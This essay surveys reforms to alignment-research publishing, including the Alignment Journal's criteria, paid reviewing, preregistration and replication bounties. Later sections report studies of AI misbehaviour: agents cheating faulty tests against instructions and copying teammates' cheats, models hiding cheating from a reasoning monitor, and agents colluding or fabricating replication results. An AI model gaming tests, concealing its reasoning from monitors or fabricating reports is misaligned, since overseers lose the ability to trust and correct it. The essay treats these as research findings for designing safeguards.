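Conferences have begun using AI to help review papers. The Alignment Journal's survey of these experiments describes a pilot at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where each of 22,977 submissions received one AI-written review, without a score, for less than $1 per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and finding technical errors was among the largest advantages. The AI reviews were weaker at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said that an AI review had changed their evaluation. Newer models are probably better both at finding errors and at judging novelty and significance. If AI can check correctness cheaply, expert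 judgement of whether a correct paper matters will be the scarce resource in reviewing.

### The Alignment Journal's standards

The Alignment Journal grew out of ILIAD, an alignment conference that about 120 people attended in 2024. The organisers took more than eight months to publish nine papers from it, a delay they call "silly" in Proceedings of ILIAD (2025). They asked each author to review two other randomly chosen submissions, so authors often reviewed work outside their expertise.

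Eight senior editors have authority over what the journal publishes. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe AI agents, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind. Seven advisers, among them Paul Christiano and Scott Aaronson, help with strategy but make no editorial decisions. An adviser can also act as an ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors. Philanthropic funds are paying for the first year.

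The Alignment Journal judges papers mainly on three criteria:

- **Correctness.** Proofs must be valid, methods rigorous and arguments sound. Authors must state serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper must improve our understanding of intelligent systems in a principled way. A better benchmark score generally isn't enough.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing to read now. It isn't enough that someone might find it useful one day.

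The criteria don't require "scientific novelty in the traditional strict sense", so a paper that brings existing results together or translates them for another field can qualify. The organisers had similarly said of the earlier conference proceedings that they would ask whether a paper was worth writing, not whether it was novel enough to publish. The third criterion could still favour novel papers, because a paper confirming what most researchers already believe will seldom be the most valuable thing for any of them to read.

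The journal also says it wants more negative results, such as impossibility proofs, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea when the author can explain the failure. Most of these are theoretical, and a valid counterexample, unlike most null results, settles the question.

The journal requires every paper to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A measurement of how often one chatbot lies would probably not qualify, but a theorem about when training rewards lying could. The journal welcomes experiments that test or support such a claim, and it lists rigorous studies of misalignment in leading AI systems among its interests.

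Editors reject several common kinds of paper without review:

- evaluations of what a model can do or tends to do, unless they come with a theoretical or conceptual advance
- interpretability papers that report what researchers found inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- benchmarks and datasets
- training techniques judged mainly by performance, and attacks or defences that don't engage with theory
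- position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys without deep synthesis

The journal encourages authors to share data and code but does not require it. If something needed to reproduce the work is missing, the reviewers' public summary should warn readers. Authors who don't share may therefore get a public warning, but the journal gives no open-data badge to those who do.

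### The first submissions

The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected authors, then opened to everyone on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). At that time its homepage showed four papers under review, and the journal does not appear to have published any articles yet.

Three of the four papers prove theorems. One gives conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if none of the reviewers is fully aligned. Another models how optimising an imperfect version of human values could end in catastrophe. The third removes two assumptions from an earlier theorem that a sufficiently general and capable agent must contain a model of its environment. The fourth paper surveys methods for controlling superintelligent AI, concentrating on their limitations. The last two show how the criteria might work in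 practice, since many journals would consider an extension or a critical survey less novel than a first result.

Anyone can see which papers are under review and volunteer to review them. At launch, the four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had found three. Such an early count is weak evidence of how the system will work, but finding willing experts is usually hard. In a survey cited by the journal, 75% of editors called it the hardest part of their job.

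Authors who publish in the journal can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference, but they must post it as a preprint. A young researcher with a strong theorem therefore has to choose between a new journal and a conference that hiring committees already recognise. The journal will consider papers that substantially extend an earlier conference paper, so the researcher may be able to publish a version in each.

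### Paying reviewers by length, quality and speed

Reviewers in most fields work without pay and get little credit. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Credit for Peer Review* (2018) argues that no hiring committee will care as much about a candidate's reviews as about the candidate's own research. Its author recalls that the Company of Biologists, a publisher, used to pay reviewers $25 but stopped at their request because the money wasn't worth the paperwork.

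The Alignment Journal plans to pay much more, roughly $500 to $2,000 for each review. The Alignment Journal's founders published a sample formula:

- a base payment of $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices
- double the base payment for an excellent review
- $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the public summary

The table applies it to a 20-page paper.

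| Part of the payment | Ordinary review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base payment | $500 | $500 |
| Bonus for excellence | $0 | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Public summary | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The formula rewards care more than speed. For a 20-page paper, an extra week costs the reviewer $100 and an excellent rating adds $500, so the week is worth taking if it raises the chance of that rating by more than 20 percentage points. For a 40-page paper, the base payment is $900, and an increase of about 11 points is enough.

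The bonus for writing the summary gives reviewers a small incentive to favor acceptance, because only accepted papers have summaries. If two reviewers are equally likely to be asked to write it, acceptance is worth an average of $150 to each. A similar bonus for carefully explaining a rejection would remove this incentive.

The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable for review. They estimate that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so review would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost. The homepage now advertises payment and a bonus for early reviews, but the formula was only a starting point and the rates may have changed.

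### Signed summaries of accepted papers

The second experiment gives reviewers public credit. At a normal journal, experts' long discussion of a paper leads to a decision to accept or reject it, and readers never see the discussion. At the Alignment Journal, one reviewer will also write a review summary, originally called a "reviewer abstract", to appear beside the authors' abstract. It explains what the paper contributes, how it relates to earlier work, what its weaknesses are and who should read it. All the reviewers can sign the summary.

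The founders tried this in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD conference, held in August 2025. In one summary, an anonymous reviewer called a paper's main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", but useful. In another, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann warned that readers hoping for new mathematics might find a paper's proofs anticlimactic, and said its value lay in clarifying concepts. Authors rarely write such things about their own work, and the summaries also credited the papers as useful without overstating their originality.

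Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion, and the journal plans to publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. If it rejects the paper, their names remain confidential. Confidentiality protects junior researchers from retaliation, but a reviewer who finds a fatal error may be paid and get no public credit. Reviewers can post their criticisms elsewhere, although using their own names would give up that protection.

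Authors don't have to agree with the summary. If they can't accept it, editors would first try to find a compromise, but authors can still withdraw the paper. The option to withdraw gives authors some power to soften criticism, especially while the journal is new and needs papers.

Others have proposed badges for the best reviewers. The Alignment Journal's founders doubt that a badge from a new journal would carry much weight and expect signed summaries to carry more. That seems plausible, since an employer can read a summary and judge its quality without knowing the journal. But no one appears to have tested whether employers read them.

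### What happened at ODYSSEY

The editors of the ODYSSEY proceedings also tested paying reviewers. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for writing the summary. The founders put the cost at about $850 per paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus the summary. If every review was at least useful, an average of $300 means that editors judged half of them excellent. A bonus that half of reviewers receive may not encourage much extra effort, though the $300 may have been an estimate rather than a final count.

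Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The founders suggest tying payment to the whole discussion instead of the first report. They found very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the summaries, though they had worried there would be.

This is weak evidence that paying reviewers works. The proceedings had no unpaid comparison group, and the conference deadline might explain the prompt first reports. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet issued the payments or asked reviewers what they thought of them. Comparing ODYSSEY with the slow first issue wouldn't help much, because the organisers planned other changes to the review process at the same time.

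The founders name several ways the payments could go wrong:

- Money could crowd out the wish to help. They mention the example of Israeli day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced fines for lateness.
- Reviewers could dispute an editor's judgement of quality, or suspect that favourable reviews earn more.
- Editors could favour their friends, or prefer short papers because reviewing them costs less.
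- Outsiders could see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.
- Some reviewers can't accept payment, including many government employees and foreign students. The journal plans to let reviewers direct the money to a charity, but admits that this is a much weaker incentive.

The founders say they will change or abandon the payments if these do harm. A randomised trial would help them decide. The journal could, for example, vary the bonus at random between papers and ask editors to judge the reviews without knowing the amounts. But the journal expects few submissions at first, so a trial might take years to give a clear answer.

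### Other venues that credit more than novelty

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) already uses a less demanding standard. The journal opened in March 2022, as Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022) announced in *TMLR is now accepting submissions*. Its reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether at least some readers would be interested. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* adds that authors can close a gap between claims and evidence by making smaller claims rather than running more experiments. Because a modest claim can be published if it is well supported, authors have less pressure to exaggerate.

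The approach has attracted many authors. Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024) report in *2024 TMLR Annual Report* that the journal published more than 908 papers that year, up from 550 in 2023, and received about 150 submissions a month. But an employer learns less from a paper's acceptance when many sound papers can meet the standard. The Alignment Journal deliberately sets a higher standard, and refers authors whose work might eventually be useful to someone to arXiv or a journal that judges only correctness.

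LessWrong, a forum closely connected to the Alignment Forum, has held an annual review since 2019 in which users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write reviews of them and vote on which were most valuable. Because of the delay, voters can recognize posts that were neglected at first and mark down those that drew brief attention but turned out to be wrong. However, voters choose what to read and needn't repeat any experiments, so a high rank shows that the community still values a post but doesn't show that its results replicate.

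The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that is already available and publishes their evaluations, so a paper can receive detailed criticism without a journal accepting or rejecting it. According to its *Research candidates for evaluation*, The Unjournal concentrates on economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and policy, including AI governance. For example, it has evaluated a survey of experts on safety practices at AI companies.

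The Unjournal has had trouble keeping up with AI research. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published an essay arguing that reinforcement learning was a very inefficient way to improve language models, based partly on charts with hidden axes. Six months later, The Unjournal was still deciding whether to check the argument, according to its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026). No one had independently reconstructed Ord's calculations, but several newer studies had changed the debate. The Unjournal was also considering whether to take on more technical safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal's work.

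AI could make such evaluations faster. In an early comparison of roughly 33 to 45 papers, The Unjournal found that the best models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings did with each other. That is promising for quick screening, though experts can agree about a paper and still be wrong.

### Work that still earns little credit

Researchers who replicate tests on particular models have no obvious place to publish. Suppose a company reports that its model lies to users in 10% of test conversations, and another team repeats the test with reworded prompts and also gets 10%. People deciding whether to trust the model would want to know this. But the Alignment Journal would probably reject the paper without review, and conference reviewers might say it contained nothing new. TMLR could accept it if some readers were interested, but the company might have replaced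 the model by the time the paper was published. The team could post the result on a forum the same day, where readers might check it carefully or not at all.

If the second team instead found that the test couldn't measure lying in any model, the Alignment Journal might welcome the paper as a refutation. A failed replication could therefore earn more credit than an equally careful successful one.

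The journal's narrow scope is partly a sensible division of labour. The organisers of the ILIAD proceedings wanted to avoid topics that good venues already covered, and gave almost all interpretability research as an example. The same argument applies to new benchmarks and training methods, which conferences readily publish. It is less convincing for replications, because other venues don't reward them much either.

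Experiments that find no effect are in a similar position. Suppose a researcher tries a promising way to make models more honest and finds no improvement. The Alignment Journal might publish the result if it counts against a general theory. If it only shows that one technique failed on one model, the researcher will probably have to share it in a preprint or a forum post instead.

Researchers also get little credit for rechecking a paper after publication. In 2025 the ILIAD organisers were considering a journal that would let authors keep updating their papers and have reviewers re-examine any that proved important or faulty. The Alignment Journal instead treats published articles as permanent and unchanging. A critic can still submit a refutation as a new paper, but a researcher who confirms that an important proof is sound has little to submit.

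## Which reforms suit which kinds of alignment research

Almost all the evidence on these reforms comes from psychology, medicine, economics and research funding. Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of them on alignment researchers, so the last column of the table is inference from how each kind of work is done. Alignment research is so varied that no single reform is likely to suit all of it.

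| Kind of work | Hypothesis to register? | Room to steer the result | Cost of checking | Will the model still be available? | Reforms that seem to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Rarely | In the definitions and assumptions | Low if a computer can check the proof | Not relevant | Credit for computer-checked proofs and refutations |
| Controlled training experiments | Usually | A lot | Low for small models, very high for the largest | Yes, if the developer has published it | Registered reports, shared code, replication grants |
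| Evaluations of released models | Often | A lot, at almost no cost | Usually low | Often not | Plans registered before the model's release, paid replications |
| Conceptual arguments | Rarely | In vague terms | Hours of expert reading | Not relevant | Signed reviews, later reassessment |

### Proofs and conceptual arguments

Preregistration does little for mathematicians, because they often find out what is true by trying to prove it. No choice of analysis can make an invalid proof valid, and checking proofs has become easier. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

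A computer can't judge whether a formal statement means what its authors say it means. Alignment theorists choose how to define words such as "honest", and a convenient definition can make a theorem easy to prove but useless. Journals and conferences could credit both computer-checked proofs and failed attempts, and ask human reviewers to focus on the definitions.

Conceptual arguments, such as the claim that a capable AI would resist being switched off, can be worded so loosely that no result would count against them. One remedy would be to publish each argument with a list of experimental results that would weaken it. Otherwise, signed reviews and a second look a year or two later, as in LessWrong's annual review, seem more useful than registration, because these arguments have no data to p-hack.

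### Experiments that researchers can steer

A training experiment usually has a clear hypothesis, for example that a new method will make a model more honest than the usual method does. Researchers can steer the result by choosing when to stop training, which runs to report and how carefully to tune each method. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which new methods often did no better than old ones after a more thorough search of the settings. Before training starts, reviewers of a registered report could insist that the methods be tuned equally.

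Evaluations of released models are even easier to steer towards a desired result, because another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. Varying the model, the instructions, the question and a few other choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as evidence that the result holds across models.

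If each of 20 wordings of a prompt has an independent 5% chance of giving a false positive, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

In Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the rule for handling refusals, and a history of pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried. Horton and colleagues had objected that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a result without disclosing the search, and suggests registering a whole set of models and prompts and reporting every result. The reply is convincing, but Vaccaro overstates the evidence from psychology. Vaccaro cites three studies as showing that preregistered studies have smaller effects and more null results, but one of them, van den Akker and colleagues' comparison, found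 no clear difference on either measure.

Cheap experiments also make it easy to run a study first and register it afterwards. In evaluations, researchers can guard against this simply by registering the plan before the company releases the model. Unless they had early access, they could not have chosen their prompts by looking at that model's answers.

### What machine learning has tried

*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI venues do not require preregistration and argues that they should. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted two workshops that used the registered-report format without calling it that. Researchers whose proposals were accepted could later submit the full paper, with results, to the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), where reviewers checked that they had made an honest attempt to carry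 out the plan.

| Workshop | Proposals submitted | Proposals accepted | Completed papers in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not known | At least 24 | 23 |
| 2021 | Probably about 30 | 10 | 3 |

The completed papers for 2020 appear in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, but at least one accepted proposal from the programme in Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues' *The pre-registration experiment* (2020) is not among them. For 2021, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues' *Pre-registration in a nutshell* lists the ten accepted proposals, with identification numbers as high as 29. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists only three of the ten as finished papers, under *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual*.

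The organisers reported before the 2021 workshop that they had received requests to repeat the first one (NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*), but dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists no edition after 2021. Authors in 2021 presented their proposals in December and had until May to submit results, so they received much of the recognition before doing most of the work. That may explain why so few finished, though some may have published elsewhere. The counts don't measure whether the finished papers were more accurate than ordinary ones.

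*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposed a lighter form of pre-registration. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023) explains that researchers register the data, measures of success and baselines before training, then register the method after training but before opening the test data. This lets them solve problems during training but keeps them from tuning the method to the test. Six doctoral students tried it on a problem about predicting teenage depression, but that is too few to show whether it reduces errors.

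Reforms that asked less of authors have lasted longer. In 2019 NeurIPS made authors complete a reproducibility checklist and encouraged them to share code. Pineau and colleagues report that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% to about 75% in a year. The share had already reached 67% at another conference, ICML, so part of the rise may reflect a trend across the field. Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission, and for 36% of submissions, authors said error bars did not apply to their results. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the research. NeurIPS still kept using a checklist, which by 2021 also covered ethics and social impact.

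The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, invites people to repeat published work. In the 2019 round, participants claimed 173 NeurIPS papers and reviewers assessed 84 reports. Many participants were students doing a course project. The organisers gave no overall success rate because most reports found that some of a paper's claims held up better than others.

The challenge has since offered more credit. Replicators must now get their paper accepted by TMLR, the journal that judges whether claims match the evidence. In August 2025, TMLR (2025) gave its "Reproducibility Certification" to a replication of a study of cooperation among AI agents. The challenge held its own conference at Princeton that month, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge would become an official track at this year's conference in December. People who repeat alignment experiments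 can therefore earn a journal paper and a place at a leading conference. This added credit may be why the challenge survived and the preregistration workshops did not, but that is a guess from only two cases. Another possible reason is that the challenge is much easier to join, since participants can start from someone else's finished study.

### A registered report on deception

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method makes a language model less deceptive, and uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, so the developer can't withdraw it during the study. The team hypothesizes that the method lowers the share of test conversations containing a deceptive answer from 10% to 7%.

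| Part of the plan | What the team registers | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ten copies trained with the new method and ten with the usual one, with equal data and tuning | Reporting only the best runs |
| Test | 2,000 conversations per copy, based on scenarios that the journal keeps secret until training ends | Training the model to pass the test |
| Scoring | A named version of another model labels each answer, using fixed instructions, and two people check a sample | Redefining deception afterwards |
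| Refusals | They stay in the total, but the claim fails if they rise by more than five percentage points | Treating refusals in whichever way helps |
| Main analysis | One comparison of the ten copies' deception rates with the other ten | Trying several tests |
| Check on the test | It must detect deception in an extra copy trained to deceive | A null result that nobody can interpret |

The rule about refusals, for example, can change the result. If the usual model deceives in 100 of 1,000 conversations and never refuses, its rate is 10%. If the new model deceives in 70 of 1,000 and refuses in 300, its rate is 7% of all conversations but still 10% of those it answered. The team could report a 30% reduction by counting refusals or no effect by excluding them, and either would be arithmetically correct.

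Training ten copies with each method helps because two models trained in exactly the same way can behave differently by chance. Suppose the true deception rates of copies trained with the same method vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A team that trained one copy with each method, and treated all 4,000 conversations as independent, would find a significant difference about 53% of the time even if the methods were equally good. Training ten copies with each method and comparing the copies' deception rates brings the false positive rate back to 5% and gives about 85% power to detect a fall in deception from 10% to 7%.

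Training against deception might also teach a model to hide it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked honest to a monitor. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. The team should therefore register a second test on a kind of deception that the training did not target.

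At ordinary speed, the first review might take four months and the experiment one. If competing developers release important new models at random, once every four months on average, there is a 71% chance that one will appear before the team submits its results for Stage 2. The experiment would still be valid, but fewer people might care about it. The plan could include a rule for new releases, since Vaccaro's template allows later stages that depend on conditions set in advance. For example, the team could commit to repeating the whole experiment if the developer releases a successor with public weights, and to reporting both results.

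The risk is worse for a model available only through a company's servers. The company may withdraw the model or change its behaviour without changing its name. Researchers can save every prompt and answer, which lets others reanalyse the study but not repeat it.

### How a fast version could work

A journal could cut the first review to two weeks. Authors would submit their study plan on a template, and within a day an AI reviewer would check the sample size and code and look for missing settings. The AI reviews in AAAI's pilot took less than 24 hours. Because they were weak at judging significance, two paid experts would also have a week to assess the plan. Authors would revise it in the remaining days.

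AI could also improve the experts' reports. The Alignment Journal describes an experiment at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in which an AI system privately suggested to reviewers how they could improve their reviews. Of those who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

With two weeks of review and four weeks of experiments, the chance of an important release before Stage 2 falls from 71% to 29%. Stage 2 could be quick too, because the journal would already have the analysis code and could run it on the new data. Nobody has shown that two weeks is enough for the first review, but the 2021 NeurIPS workshop took 33 days from the proposal deadline to decisions, so about a month is possible. To avoid that workshop's low completion rate, a journal could delay any talk or prize until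 the results are in.

Evaluations of released models could go faster still if a journal approved the test instead of each study. Researchers would register the scenarios, scoring and analysis once, then run the test on every important new model and publish a short update within days. Reviewers would review it again only if someone wanted to change the test. Developers could train their models to do well on a fixed test, so part of it would have to stay secret and change regularly.

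### Agents that write, review and replicate

Counting papers makes less sense when AI agents can write them. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a short description of a research area and access to papers and computers, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents produced notes, drafts and formal proofs estimated to take several months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked. Their subjects were optimisation and physical science, but much of alignment theory is similar work, so agents can probably produce it just as quickly.

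*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the main constraint on research will become testing ideas rather than coming up with them. In alignment, this would affect large training experiments most, since computing power is expensive. Evaluations cost little to run, but someone still has to decide whether the test measures the right thing. The paper also warns that agents are good at finding ways to score well in a simulation without achieving what its designers wanted. For example, an agent rewarded for lowering a model's deception score might make the model refuse more questions.

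Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, use a formal model to show how cheap papers and superficial reviews could reinforce each other. Authors either write papers designed to please reviewers or do riskier exploratory work, and reviewers either read carefully or rely on surface signs of quality. If *y* is the share of superficial reviews,

advantage of writing to please = *α* + *βy*,

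where *α* is the advantage when every review is careful and *β* is how much it grows as reviews become superficial.

Suppose an author values acceptance at ten units, the effort of exploratory work at minus four and the effort of writing to please reviewers at minus one. Careful reviewers accept 60% of exploratory papers and 20% of papers written to please, while superficial reviewers accept 40% of exploratory papers and 60% of papers written to please. Then *α* is −1 and *β* is 6, so the author does better by writing to please once more than 17% of reviews are superficial. If AI halves the effort of writing to please, the threshold falls to 8%. When many more such papers are then submitted, reviewers have less time for each one, and more of them review superficially.

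Once a field is in this state, no author or reviewer gains much by changing alone. In Liu and colleagues' model, paying for careful reviews and audits can reverse the cycle, and even temporary support can have a lasting effect if it is large enough. They present the model as a warning rather than a forecast, and nobody has measured these quantities for alignment research.

Audits work better when the auditor can see how the research was done. Liu and colleagues cite a test by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden faults in research by AI systems. Accuracy was 53.7% with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with code, logs and other records of the work. Newer models may be better at both writing and checking, but seeing the records will probably still help. Venues should therefore require complete logs of research by agents, including failed runs, as well as the final data and code.

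AI agents also weaken registered reports by making it easier to run a study secretly before registering it. A psychologist who did this would have to recruit all the participants, but an agent could run a small training experiment ten times over a weekend and then write a plan for the version that worked. Keeping the test scenarios secret from researchers reduces this problem, because they can rehearse the experiment but can't see the final result in advance.

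### Bounties for replication

If agents can rerun an evaluation for a few dollars, a funder could offer a bounty to anyone who does so. In *MACC*, Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) propose a shared platform on which agents from different organisations record their results. When one agent reproduced another's result under the same conditions, both would receive a reward, which would give authors a reason to describe their work fully. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers. It succeeded for 85% of the papers whose authors helped and 4% of those whose authors didn't reply, although authors may have been more willing to help if their papers were sound.

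Oyama and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they warn that agents might collude or submit large numbers of fabricated results. Rewarding successful reproduction makes both problems worse, so a bounty should pay the same whatever the result.

It would also need audits. Suppose the bounty is $200, an honest rerun costs $50, and an audit always detects fabrication. An agent's owner who fabricates a report saves $50 but loses the $200 if caught, so the funder would have to audit more than 25% of reports to make honesty more profitable. If replicators also had to put down an $800 deposit, which they would lose if caught, auditing just over 5% would be enough. The deposit could exclude students and independent researchers, so the funder might waive it for people with a record of sound replications.

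### Cheating that spreads

Even a few dishonest reports could affect other agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated this way. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

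Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, much like a retraction, cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, especially if they came early. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted in the record. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

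Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so applying the results to scientific papers is an extrapolation. The results suggest that agents that learn from published research could copy its bad habits as well as its methods. A replication platform could hide each agent's report until the others have finished, and explain why a report was rejected instead of only marking it as rejected. Since models differ so much, the platform should also use several, preferably from different companies.

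### Lotteries and replication grants for funders

Conference reviewers in machine learning disagree enough to give lotteries some support. In 2014, NeurIPS had two separate groups review 10% of its submissions. Pineau and colleagues report that the groups disagreed on about 26% of these papers, and on 57% of those accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that authors with one accepted and one rejected paper considered the rejected one better about a third of the time. Grant reviewers have even less to go on than conference reviewers, who judge finished papers. But alignment funders may know their small field better than a conference reviewer does.

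A lottery seems to suit small grants for theory and early ideas best, because many proposals are plausible and a bad choice wastes little money. It is a poor way to allocate large amounts of computing power, or to fund work that could itself be dangerous, unless reviewers have first removed the risky proposals. Agents add a new problem because they can write many proposals that pass a threshold. If 100 people each enter one proposal and the funder draws ten, everyone has a 10% chance. If one of them enters ten proposals instead, that person has a 63% chance of winning at least one grant. A limit of one proposal per person would prevent this, if applicants can't enter under other people's names.

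The case for replication grants is stronger for training experiments than for cheap evaluations or theory, because repeating a large training run may cost more than any volunteer can afford. Bounties can cover cheap evaluations, and theorists can increasingly rely on proof checkers. Funders should start with results that companies or governments use to decide whether a model is safe. The Dutch replication grants suggest that researchers will apply for such money, though most of those projects were in the social sciences.

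Funding alone isn't enough to repeat experiments on the largest models, because outsiders can't retrain a company's private model. A funder could pay for a smaller version of the experiment on an open-weight model, but a failure might only mean that the method needs a larger one. The company could instead give an independent team access to its systems and agree beforehand to let the team publish whatever it finds. This agreement would work much like in-principle acceptance, except that the company, rather than a journal, would give up the power to block publication of a disappointing result.
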